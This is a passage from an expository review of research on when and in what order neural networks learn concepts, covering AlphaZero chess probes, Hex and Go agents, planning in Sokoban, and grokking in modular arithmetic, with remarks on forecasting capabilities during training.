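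McGrath and colleagues plot a concept's probe scores against training step and block, and call this a what-when-where plot. It includes two baselines: block zero shows how well a probe does on the raw input, and step zero shows how well it does on a network with random weights. A score above both must come from training. As a third check, the team gave the positions random labels, and the probes scored zero everywhere. This check is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task because no test position had appeared in training, so even a probe that memorised every label would have scored zero.

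### What the network learned first

Many of the concepts that chess players have names for became readable at around the same time, roughly 3% of the way through training. The probes for these concepts scored low in every block until about 32,000 steps, and then the scores rose quickly. From then on, scores typically increased from block to block through the first ten blocks and stayed level in the rest.

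This leaves little order to forecast from. Someone who looked at the plots at 20,000 steps would have seen low scores for most concepts and couldn't have told which would rise next. But the concepts may have formed less simultaneously than they appear to have. Stockfish's terms overlap, since its total score includes material (the value of the pieces each side has left). Once a network represents material, anything correlated with material becomes easier to read. Widely spaced checkpoints could also hide an order. In the games that Kramnik later reviewed, each version had trained for twice as long as the one before. At that spacing, concepts that formed at 17,000 and 31,000 steps would seem to have formed at the same time.

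Some plots have a different shape, which a single emergence time would not capture. The score for "the opponent threatens checkmate in one move" kept rising through all 20 blocks, which suggests that the later blocks do some looking ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair was clearest only very late in training. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read and then harder again, and after 100,000 steps its material score became harder to read from the later blocks.

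To find out which concepts the network's judgement followed, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output from the concepts themselves:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the value. The weights were fitted again at each checkpoint, so a growing weight means the network's evaluation follows that concept more closely. With only the differences in piece counts as inputs, the weights after 128,000 steps were close to the conventional piece values, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

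They then entered six of Stockfish's broader terms. The weights for material and space differed significantly from zero at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps, and grew substantially from 32,000 on. The sixth term, imbalance, briefly received a small weight at 32,000 steps, which then dropped back to about zero. Probes could nonetheless read imbalance from the early blocks, though not from the last, so the network seems to compute something like imbalance and then make little use of it.

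Before seeing the other results, Kramnik assessed the same period by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from a single training run. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which he thought evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step one 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss, and he thought the main difference was king safety in unbalanced positions. The 128,000-step version won 52 games, drew 20 and lost 8 against the 64,000-step one (the published figures add up to 80 games, not 100). It was better at evaluating which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference in quiet positional play and endgames.

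The table compares his assessment with the fitted weights.

| Criterion | Material | King safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weight differs from zero | 2,000 steps | after 8,000 |
| Main growth of the weight | 10,000 to 30,000 | 32,000 and later |
| Kramnik's assessment | crude at 16,000, solid at 32,000 | better at 64,000 than at 32,000, and better again at 128,000 |

Material comes first in every row, but the training step at which it counts as learned ranges from 2,000 to 32,000, and would be 128,000 if the criterion were near-conventional piece values. A study that used a strict criterion for material and a lenient one for king safety would find that king safety was learned before material.

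These results don't show that the network has to learn material first. McGrath and colleagues find it reasonable that a network would learn basic piece values before mobility, but they did not test whether a network that hadn't learned piece values could still learn mobility. Their probes and value model both measure correlation, and material may come first simply because it is the best predictor of a game's result. That would fit the theories that networks learn strong or frequently useful patterns first.

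A network that has to learn the rules of chess goes through an earlier stage. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's moves, without telling it which moves were legal. In the position they used as an illustration, it first learned to move its own side's pieces. Across many positions, its preferred move became legal before it gave high probability to all the legal moves. This order held first for ordinary positions and then for positions unlike any in training. Part of the order follows from the definitions, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to the full set of legal moves must also prefer a legal move. We would expect that part in every run, whatever the random seed, but no similar logic guarantees that a network will learn about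 material before king safety.

### How much a few runs can establish

McGrath and colleagues also published what-when-where plots for a second seed. Readers can compare the two sets by eye, but the team did not calculate how closely the order of concept learning matched between seeds.

Two runs are weak evidence about the order in which a network learns any single pair of concepts. If a network learns A before B in a share q of all possible runs, two runs will both show A first with probability q², which is still about 5% when q is only 0.22. So even when both runs show A first, B could still come first in most runs. To conclude with 95% confidence that A comes first in at least 80% of runs, one would need 14 runs that all show A first.

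Two runs provide more evidence about the list as a whole, because a high rank correlation between them would be very unlikely if their orders of more than a hundred concepts were unrelated. But many of these concepts overlap, and many became readable at nearly the same time, so much of the ranking would depend on small differences in timing. The second run could therefore confirm that the burst comes at around 32,000 steps without confirming any order within it. Both runs also used the same architecture and training method, so their agreement could not show what would happen if a developer changed either.

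The weights in the value model come from three seeds, with three samples from each. McGrath and colleagues report the averages with 95% confidence intervals, which is decent evidence that material comes before king safety on average. We can't tell from these results whether material came first in every run.

More runs would settle much of this, and they need not use as much compute as AlphaZero's. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) presents a lightweight chess environment with several board sizes. Hammersborg and Strümke trained self-play agents in it, probed which concepts the agents acquired during training, and published the code for groups without large computers. Researchers could use a similar setup to train agents from the dozens of random seeds that a proper estimate requires, although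 results from a small board might not hold on the full one.

### Openings and the history of human play

Chess players have recorded their games for centuries, and their choice of openings has changed as their understanding of the game has. McGrath and colleagues used this record to ask whether AlphaZero repeats human history. They measured how varied the first moves were by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

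where pᵢ is the probability of move i. An entropy of H bits is as varied as an even choice among 2^H moves.

| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

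AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them down, whereas humans almost always opened with 1. e4 at first, which moves the king's pawn two squares, and gradually added alternatives.

McGrath and colleagues say the reason for this difference is unclear. They suggest that people and networks may really differ, or that the human record may cover the collective knowledge of fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's includes its games as a beginner. The second explanation seems to account for much of the difference, because the human record has no equivalent of AlphaZero's first 25,000 training steps. A network with random weights starts by choosing almost evenly among moves, whereas the players in the oldest recorded games had already rejected most of the bad ones.

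Early in training, AlphaZero's opening choices stayed close to even, but they changed quickly between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The network came to favour 1. e4 and 1. d4, and the combined probability it gave to four common replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. After 1. e4 e5 it briefly favoured 2. d4, then switched to 2. Nf3, the usual human choice. McGrath and colleagues describe the sequence as piece values first, then a burst of opening knowledge, then hundreds of thousands of steps of refinement. They suggest that by the time of the burst, the network had acquired the concepts it needed to recognise good openings. The timing fits this explanation, but a general improvement in play could also have produced both the piece values and the opening knowledge.

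The later refinement of AlphaZero's opening play depended on the random seed. In the Ruy Lopez opening (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5), Black's two main replies are 3…a6 and 3…Nf6, the Berlin defence. Human theory considered the Berlin slightly worse for many years, until Kramnik took it up in top-level play, and many experts now consider the two equally good. Of four AlphaZero runs, two ended with 92.8% and 88.9% of their probability on the Berlin. The other two ended with 5.5% and 7.7% on the Berlin, and 89.2% and 85.8% on 3…a6. If the replies are equally good, small accidents early in training may have determined which one ended up with most of the probability in each run.

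McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero "does not precisely recapitulate human history", which seems too mild for the openings. AlphaZero's range of first moves changed in the opposite direction from that of human players, and its training runs differed in how they played the Ruy Lopez. The similarities are that AlphaZero learned about material early and ended up with conventional piece values and several standard opening moves.

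That last similarity is to the order in which people teach chess, not to the game's history. McGrath and colleagues remark that piece values are among the first things a beginner learns. Strong players knew that a queen is worth more than a pawn long before the first games in the archive. Teachers choose their order partly because piece values are easy to explain and immediately useful. The order in a child's development is different because it depends on what the child can remember and reason about at a given age. A seven-year-old and a forty-year-old can take the same beginners' course, but only the seven-year-old is still developing those abilities. The AlphaZero study has data on the history of human play but none on children, and it mentions beginners only in passing.

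Opening history is also an imperfect record of what players understood. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) analysed five decades of high-level games and found that professionals' choices depended on how common a move was, how often it won, and whether the very best players used it. In many positions they leaned towards rarer moves, and a high win rate had no strong influence. The study connects this with how players prepare, by studying openings in advance and trying to guess what their opponents have studied. Some of the growing variety in human openings may therefore come from avoiding an opponent's preparation, a reason to vary moves that AlphaZero doesn't have because it only plays itself.

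A better human comparison might rank concepts by the playing strength at which people start to use them. *Playing Dumb* (2026) comes close to this with Maia-2, a network that imitates human players at different skill levels. The study keeps the weights fixed, changes only the skill level Maia-2 is set to imitate, and probes for 172 concepts at each level. The resulting order would still not show how one person learns, since the beginners and experts Maia-2 imitates are different people, but it would include beginners, whom the opening archive leaves out.

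### Concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues could find only the concepts they had written functions for. The scores for most of these concepts stopped rising by the tenth block, so the remaining blocks must either choose moves or compute things the functions did not cover. They also tried a method that splits the activations into recurring parts without human labels, but could not explain most of the parts it found in the later blocks.

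In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, which no sequence taken from human history or a textbook could include. The first sign that such concepts exist came from comparing the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those on positions from grandmaster games. In the 19th block, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

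They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for a sparse v such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every move, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. The result is a property that the preferred plan has more of. The starting positions were ones in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. A gap of that size means that the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. Choosing positions this way makes it likely that the concepts are ones AlphaZero learned late. It also means that the study can't tell us whether concepts unknown to people generally come late, because it did not search for early ones.

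Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero and that activations from AlphaZero's games captured better than activations from human games. They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In total, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterward. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, the solution was to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a lasting advantage, a trade that goes against the piece values AlphaZero had learned first.

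Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the players may simply have started to look for more counterintuitive moves. A second group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped separate that effect from learning the concepts. The experiment also doesn't show that the concepts are entirely new, and Schut and colleagues note that many combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

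Their test of whether a concept could be taught also gives evidence about the order of learning. For each concept, they used the latest checkpoint that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the example positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the checkpoint on some of the examples and tested it on others. In the cases they show, a checkpoint from 16,000 steps took only 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

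The test measured agreement on moves, so the early network may not have formed the same internal concept. But it could evidently learn these moves well before it would have through self-play. It was held back at least partly by a lack of the right examples, which self-play supplied slowly. A timetable measured under self-play would therefore have been badly wrong for a run in which someone selected the training positions.

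## Concepts in Hex and Go

AlphaZero's network and search can become able to use a concept at different times. McGrath and colleagues mostly examined the network, and found that many chess concepts became readable in it at about the same point early in training. Lovering and colleagues tested the network and the search separately on the board game Hex, and also checked whether the program could use each concept to win.

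### Nine concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, in this case nine by nine. Black has to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and white has to connect the left and right edges. Pieces stay where they are for the rest of the game, and a draw is impossible. An opponent can easily block a chain that grows one neighbouring cell at a time, so good players leave gaps that they can always close later. The simplest such pattern is the bridge, which consists of two pieces of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

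Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from guides for human players. Seven help a player connect: the bridge, three larger patterns for the middle of the board, one for reaching an edge, and two that decide who wins a ladder, a chase in which the defender must answer every move. The other two concern moves to avoid. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell is empty but effectively filled by one player.

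They tested 21 checkpoints of a publicly available agent. For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept. Some boards contained the pattern among random enemy pieces, and others had the pattern's own pieces scattered across the board. As a control for selectivity, they rearranged the cells of every board using the same random permutation, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns.

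The researchers built 100 positions per concept for the behavioural tests. In the positions for the seven connecting concepts, the opponent was about to complete a chain, so the agent could win only by using the concept. The positions had to be this strict because training rewards the agent for winning but not for winning quickly. In one position where the agent already had a guaranteed win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. For dead and captured cells, the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it filled the cell.

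### The search before the network

The behavioural tests showed that the network learned each concept in stages. First, the correct move's score rose relative to the other moves. Then the search began to choose that move, and later it became the network's own first choice. The bridge became usable about 60% of the way through training. Lovering and colleagues dated the first improvement on each test to the point where it had gained 5% over its starting value. By this measure, behaviour generally improved before probe accuracy did.

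The network probably follows the search because training adjusts it to predict the moves the search chooses. But Lovering and colleagues point out that the order could have been different. The network also learns to predict who will win, so it might have learned the bridge that way first and then guided the search towards it.

The search may also have passed some of these tests without anything like the concept of a bridge. In a forced position, the correct reply to an attack on a bridge can complete the chain and end the game. If the search happens to try this move, the win follows from the rules of the game, whatever the network has learned. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: one could read all their positions for connecting concepts as tests of whether the agent interrupts an opponent about to win.

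They found no obvious order between concepts. The network receives the cells as a flat list, with no information about which ones are neighbours, so they tested whether it learns the layout of the board first by comparing the first-layer weights for different cells. Neighbouring cells began to have similar weights only about halfway through training, around the time the other concepts were forming. With about 20 checkpoints, each interval covers roughly 5% of training if the checkpoints are evenly spaced, so the analysis could have missed a finer order. The main results also come from a single trained agent. The error bars reflect different sets of boards and probes, so they don't show how much the order would vary between training runs.

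The agent did worst on the moves to avoid. At the end of training, it still played moves that couldn't affect the game in 25% of those tests. The probes also detected these concepts less clearly than the others, so the network may represent them poorly. But the agent had no reason to avoid wasted moves in these tests, because it could make them and still win. When the team removed the threat of losing from the tests for connecting concepts, those pass rates fell too. The scores alone therefore don't show that the network learns dead cells after bridges. Capability tests can be misleading in the same way if the model loses nothing by failing them.

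### Testing the network or the whole program

Someone monitoring this training run could test either the network's first choice of move or the whole program, including its search. The first test takes less compute, but at some checkpoints it would have missed a concept that the program could already use to win. If the capability were hazardous, the result with search would be the one that mattered, because people would use the program that way.

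The gap between a program's playing strength with and without search can be very large. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero, both ways on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
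| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Tested alone, AlphaGo Zero's network would have ranked slightly below a Go program from 2015. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

The result also depends on how much search the tester allows. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and measured how its strength changed with the number of rollouts, the steps by which the search explores possible continuations. Doubling the rollouts added about 200 Elo points even for the final model, though less when it played black. A tester who allowed 1,600 rollouts per move could therefore underestimate the program's strength at 25,600 by roughly 800 points.

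Testing the whole program also helps predict what the network will do. The network learns from the search, so if the search already uses a concept, the network will probably use it later. Few of the orders measured in other networks have such a clear mechanism. But this method can't give advance warning of the program's own capabilities, because the program already has the capability once the search uses the concept.

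To forecast a capability, a monitor would need a sign that appears before the capability does, and the only candidate in the Hex study is the rise in the correct move's score. Lovering and colleagues counted the positions in which this score was more than one standard deviation above the average for all moves. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen move would pass about 16% of the time, so only a share well above that would be informative. Using this score also requires knowing the correct move in advance, which is easy for a bridge but may not be for a capability that nobody has seen yet.

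### Ladders in Go

In Go, players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A ladder starts when the attacker leaves a group with only one such point. The defender extends the group and gains a second point, the attacker fills one of the two, and the defender has to extend again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group, but a single one of the defender's stones in its path can save the group. Reading a ladder to the end may mean looking 50 moves ahead, yet even amateurs can do it because nearly every move is forced.

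AlphaGo Zero began learning Go much as human beginners do, but it was late to learn ladders, capturing sequences that beginners learn early. Silver and colleagues describe games from a three-day training run that started with random play. After three hours, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it showed the fundamentals of territory, influence and life-and-death (which groups can avoid capture). By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only "much later in training" than other elements of the game. They give no date or test score for ladders, so it is unclear how far the order differed from the human one.

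Tian and colleagues collected 100 positions involving ladders from online games played by an earlier version of their program, and tested how often the new network made mistakes on them throughout 1.5 million training steps. The error rate fluctuated considerably. It generally fell while the learning rate stayed the same, rose after each of the two learning rate cuts, and then fell again. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts per move generally reduced mistakes, but the program still made some late in training.

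These fluctuations make the concept hard to date, because the network could pass a threshold and then fall below it again. One remedy is to require the score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row, though this would shorten any warning. A general measure of strength can hide such reversals. When Tian and colleagues rated each version only against the one before it, the ratings rose fairly steadily, but a tournament among all the versions showed a loss of skill between steps 300,000 and 400,000.

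General strength also poorly predicted the program's skill at ladders. The earlier version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, even though it was visibly weak at ladders in some of those games. A program can therefore beat professionals before it has mastered what beginners are taught. Similarly, a model's failure at a skill people find elementary is weak evidence that it lacks advanced hazardous capabilities.

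### Why ladders come late

Tian and colleagues suspect that the cause is the convolutional network, which computes its output for each point from the points around it and applies the same rule everywhere on the board. This suits local patterns, but the result of a ladder can depend on a stone on the far side. The network should be able to cover that distance, since the roughly 40 layers in a network of this size are enough to cross the board if each passes information one point further. Learning to trace the ladder's zigzag from layer to layer is harder, and Tian and colleagues think the network memorises particular situations instead.

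In a blog post on the same work, Facebook AI (2019) suggests that each extra length of ladder probably needs extra training. People, by contrast, see a repeating pattern and can continue it to any length. If this is right, the network doesn't learn ladders at a single point in training, because it would learn short ones well before long ones. Grouping the 100 positions by ladder length would be a simple check, but neither account includes this breakdown.

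The search has trouble with ladders too, because it chooses which moves to explore partly by probability. If it follows each correct move with a probability of 95%, its chance of following a 30-move ladder to the end in one attempt is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For 50 moves, the chance is about 8%. Errors compound in the same way in long answers, which makes them hard to get exactly right. The calculation somewhat overstates the search's difficulty, since a real search returns to lines that look promising, which would also explain why more rollouts helped.

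These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them by training a different architecture on the same games. How often ladders appear in training may also matter. Strong players rarely play out a ladder when both can see how it will end, so self-play may produce few complete examples. Developers can also remove the difficulty by including information about ladder outcomes in the network's input, as they did for the original AlphaGo and the later program KataGo. Ladders would probably come much earlier in any order measured on these programs.

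Whether networks learn concepts in the same order as people therefore depends on the network's design as well as the game. People and networks both learn piece values early in chess. In Go, ladders are harder for a network than for a person who can follow one line of forced moves, because the network has to learn the same calculation across many layers.

### A predicted order that mostly failed

Tian and colleagues also tried to predict the order in which the network would learn from the way it is trained. At the start of training, the search is essentially random except near the end of a game, where it can use the actual score. They therefore expected the network to learn endgame moves first, and this knowledge to spread back to the middle game and then the opening. To test this, they measured how often the network's moves matched those of their earlier program and of human professionals.

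Agreement on moves 1 to 60 did lag behind the rest, but Tian and colleagues traced the lag to overfitting early in training. Moves 61 to 120 and 121 to 180 improved at almost the same rate, although the theory predicts a clear difference between them. Tian and colleagues call the trend weak. Facebook AI makes a much stronger claim, that the program learns "in the opposite direction of human players", but the measurements don't support it. They also don't cover moves after the 180th, where one would expect the effect to be strongest.

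The program's agreement with professional Go players' moves stopped rising at about 46% after some 125,000 steps, or 8% of training, but the program kept getting stronger. Learning would have seemed nearly over if it had been measured only by agreement with human moves.

### Planning inside the network

In Hex and Go, a tester can switch off the search and see what the network does alone. When the network itself has learned to plan, there is no separate search to switch off. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a network in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Their agent has no built-in search, but it processes each position several times before moving.

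The team probed for two concepts on every square of the board, which together amount to a plan: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They measured how well probes could read both concepts at 50 checkpoints, one every million steps, over the first fifth of training. At each checkpoint, they also made the agent wait five steps before its first move and counted how many extra levels it then solved. The two measures correlated strongly, and the agent benefited reliably from the extra time only once probes could read the plan well enough from its activations.

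Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if neither depends on the other. Bush and colleagues have better evidence from interventions on the trained agent. They added the directions found by the probes to the agent's activations, trying to make it take a longer route than necessary. This worked in 56% to 99% of attempts, depending on the concept and layer, compared with 4% to 34% for random directions.

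In Hex, the probes improved later than behaviour, whereas in Sokoban the two improved together. This is probably because the Hex program searches outside the network, where the probes can't detect it, while the Sokoban agent plans in the activations that the probes read. If so, a monitor using probes would be more likely to detect planning in time when it happens inside the network. But the Sokoban result doesn't show that the probes give any lead time, because it relates the two measures without showing that one rises first.

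The benefit of extra time is also an unreliable measure of planning later in training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and found that most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They suggest that the agent had become better at judging when to take more time on the medium levels. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles. A tester could easily mistake the declining benefit for a decline in planning, when the agent may only have learned to take extra time without being made to wait.

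## Grokking in modular arithmetic

In the board games, researchers could test only for concepts they had thought of in advance. But they have worked out the whole algorithm that a trained network uses for one small task, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and can follow that algorithm as it forms. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task early on, then much later, quite suddenly, start to get new examples right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

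### Memorising first

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition or division modulo a prime number. Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 70 gives 7. The network receives each number as a separate symbol with no indication of its size, so it can learn about the numbers only from how they combine.

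Their most extreme example was division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half, where it improved very little in the first 100,000. The delay also grew quickly as they removed training data. On a task of combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table as training data, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by between five and eight.

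Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training, about 3,830, and the rest for testing. Each training step was one epoch, a full pass through the training sums. The network had memorised these sums by about epoch 1,400, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

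### Adding numbers as angles

The network solves the task by placing the numbers on a circle. If 113 equal steps make a full turn, each step is about 3.19°, so 50 sits at 159.3° and 70 at 223.0°. These angles add up to 382.3°, which is a full turn plus 22.3°. Removing the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113, and leaves 22.3°, the position of 7.

The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them by a standard identity:

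cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 50 and 70 this gives (−0.935)(−0.731) − (0.354)(−0.682) = 0.925, the cosine of 22.3°. A similar identity then gives a score for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

where w = 2πk/113. The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. The whole number k is the frequency, which says how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The example above used k = 1, but the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how these five frequencies score three candidate answers to 50 + 70, if all five count equally.

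| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 15 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. Adding the other frequencies clearly separates the two.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's output. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Keeping only those frequencies reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output slightly hurts performance. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the network relies on these frequencies. Networks trained from four other seeds used the same algorithm with different frequencies, three or four each. One of them used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

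### Three phases

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints and split the network's output into two parts. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the circle algorithm works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can still answer from memory. They used these measures to divide training into three phases.

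| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network answers all the training sums correctly but still fails on unseen ones, and its performance on both hardly changes. Meanwhile, it gradually replaces memorised answers with the algorithm, so removing the key frequencies harms its performance more and more. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps in the cleanup phase, when the algorithm is already in place and the network sheds the memorised part, which had been interfering with its answers to those sums.

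The likely cause of grokking is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Memorising more examples requires larger weights overall, while the algorithm needs the same weights however many sums it covers. Both give the right answers on the training sums, so weight decay pushes the network towards the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example, but Nanda and colleagues suggest that bursts of instability during training can have a similar effect.

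The delay also depends on the amount of data. The networks generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the table, but had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% or less. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes a memorisation phase followed by two stages of generalisation.

### Hidden progress without memorisation

A sudden jump in accuracy can also hide gradual progress when there is nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks with fresh examples at each step. They used the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues later used, where the network has to find the few bits that matter. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly.

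Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none succeeded almost immediately. Some should have if the network were guessing combinations of bits until it hit the right one, which is how training looks from the outside. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

Their explanation is that even at the start of training, the gradient differs slightly between the relevant bits and the others. The difference is too small to affect accuracy at first, but it accumulates from step to step. For an idealised network, they proved that nearly all the training time passes with an error rate of at least 49%. To see the progress during this period, they tracked

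ρ = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|,

the largest change in any single weight since the start. It grew gradually while accuracy was flat, and its curve looked different when the network trained on pure noise.

This measure doesn't require knowing the relevant bits, so someone could compute it during a first run. But it would show only that the network was learning something, which is informative when there is just one thing to learn. A language model learns many things at once, so some of its weights will always be moving.

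### Measures that need the solution

Restricted and excluded loss describe how grokking happened, but nobody could have used them to predict it in that run, because they depend on key frequencies that come from the finished network and differ from seed to seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on network mechanisms, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

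Decoding one run does help with the next. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value, so one needn't know beforehand which frequencies the network will use. Someone monitoring a run would still need to know that the network will solve the task with waves, and would not know how high the value has to be before the jump comes. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict the timing.

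*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) shows that detecting grokking early can depend on knowing what structure to look for. It measured how many of a network's units had settled on the same frequency as the network learned multiplication modulo a prime. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so the waves show up clearly only when the answers are listed by exponent. With the answers in that order, the signal crossed its threshold before grokking in 55 of 60 networks, by an average of 890 to 2,850 steps depending on the prime. The same activations gave an early signal in only 12 networks when the answers were in ordinary numerical order.

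Even the better reading was poor at predicting when a network would grok. Across all the tasks in the study, the rank correlation between the time of the signal and the time of grokking was only 0.18. All 179 networks that grokked had memorised their training examples first, and the average gap between memorising and grokking was longer than the signal's average lead. Almost anything that happens early in training will precede grokking, so an early signal is of little use for forecasting unless it also separates runs that will grok from runs that won't, or runs that grok early from runs that grok late. An earlier version of the paper described such a signal as a cause of grokking and the earliest available predictor of it, but Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims.

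### Predicting the jump without the solution

Other researchers have looked for signals that require no knowledge of the algorithm. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used oscillations in the training loss. They trained networks on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. The settings that produced the relevant oscillations were largely those under which the network had generalised by step 10,000.

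This could save computing time when searching for good settings, but it predicts only whether a network will generalise, not when. Notsawo and colleagues also counted every run that generalised as grokking, with or without a long delay. And because they compared different settings, the oscillations may mostly reflect the learning rate and weight decay, which the developer already knows. A harder test would keep the settings fixed and predict which seeds grok. Nanda and colleagues saw many one-layer networks grok without the instabilities that often accompany grokking, so if the oscillations come from those instabilities, they can't be essential.

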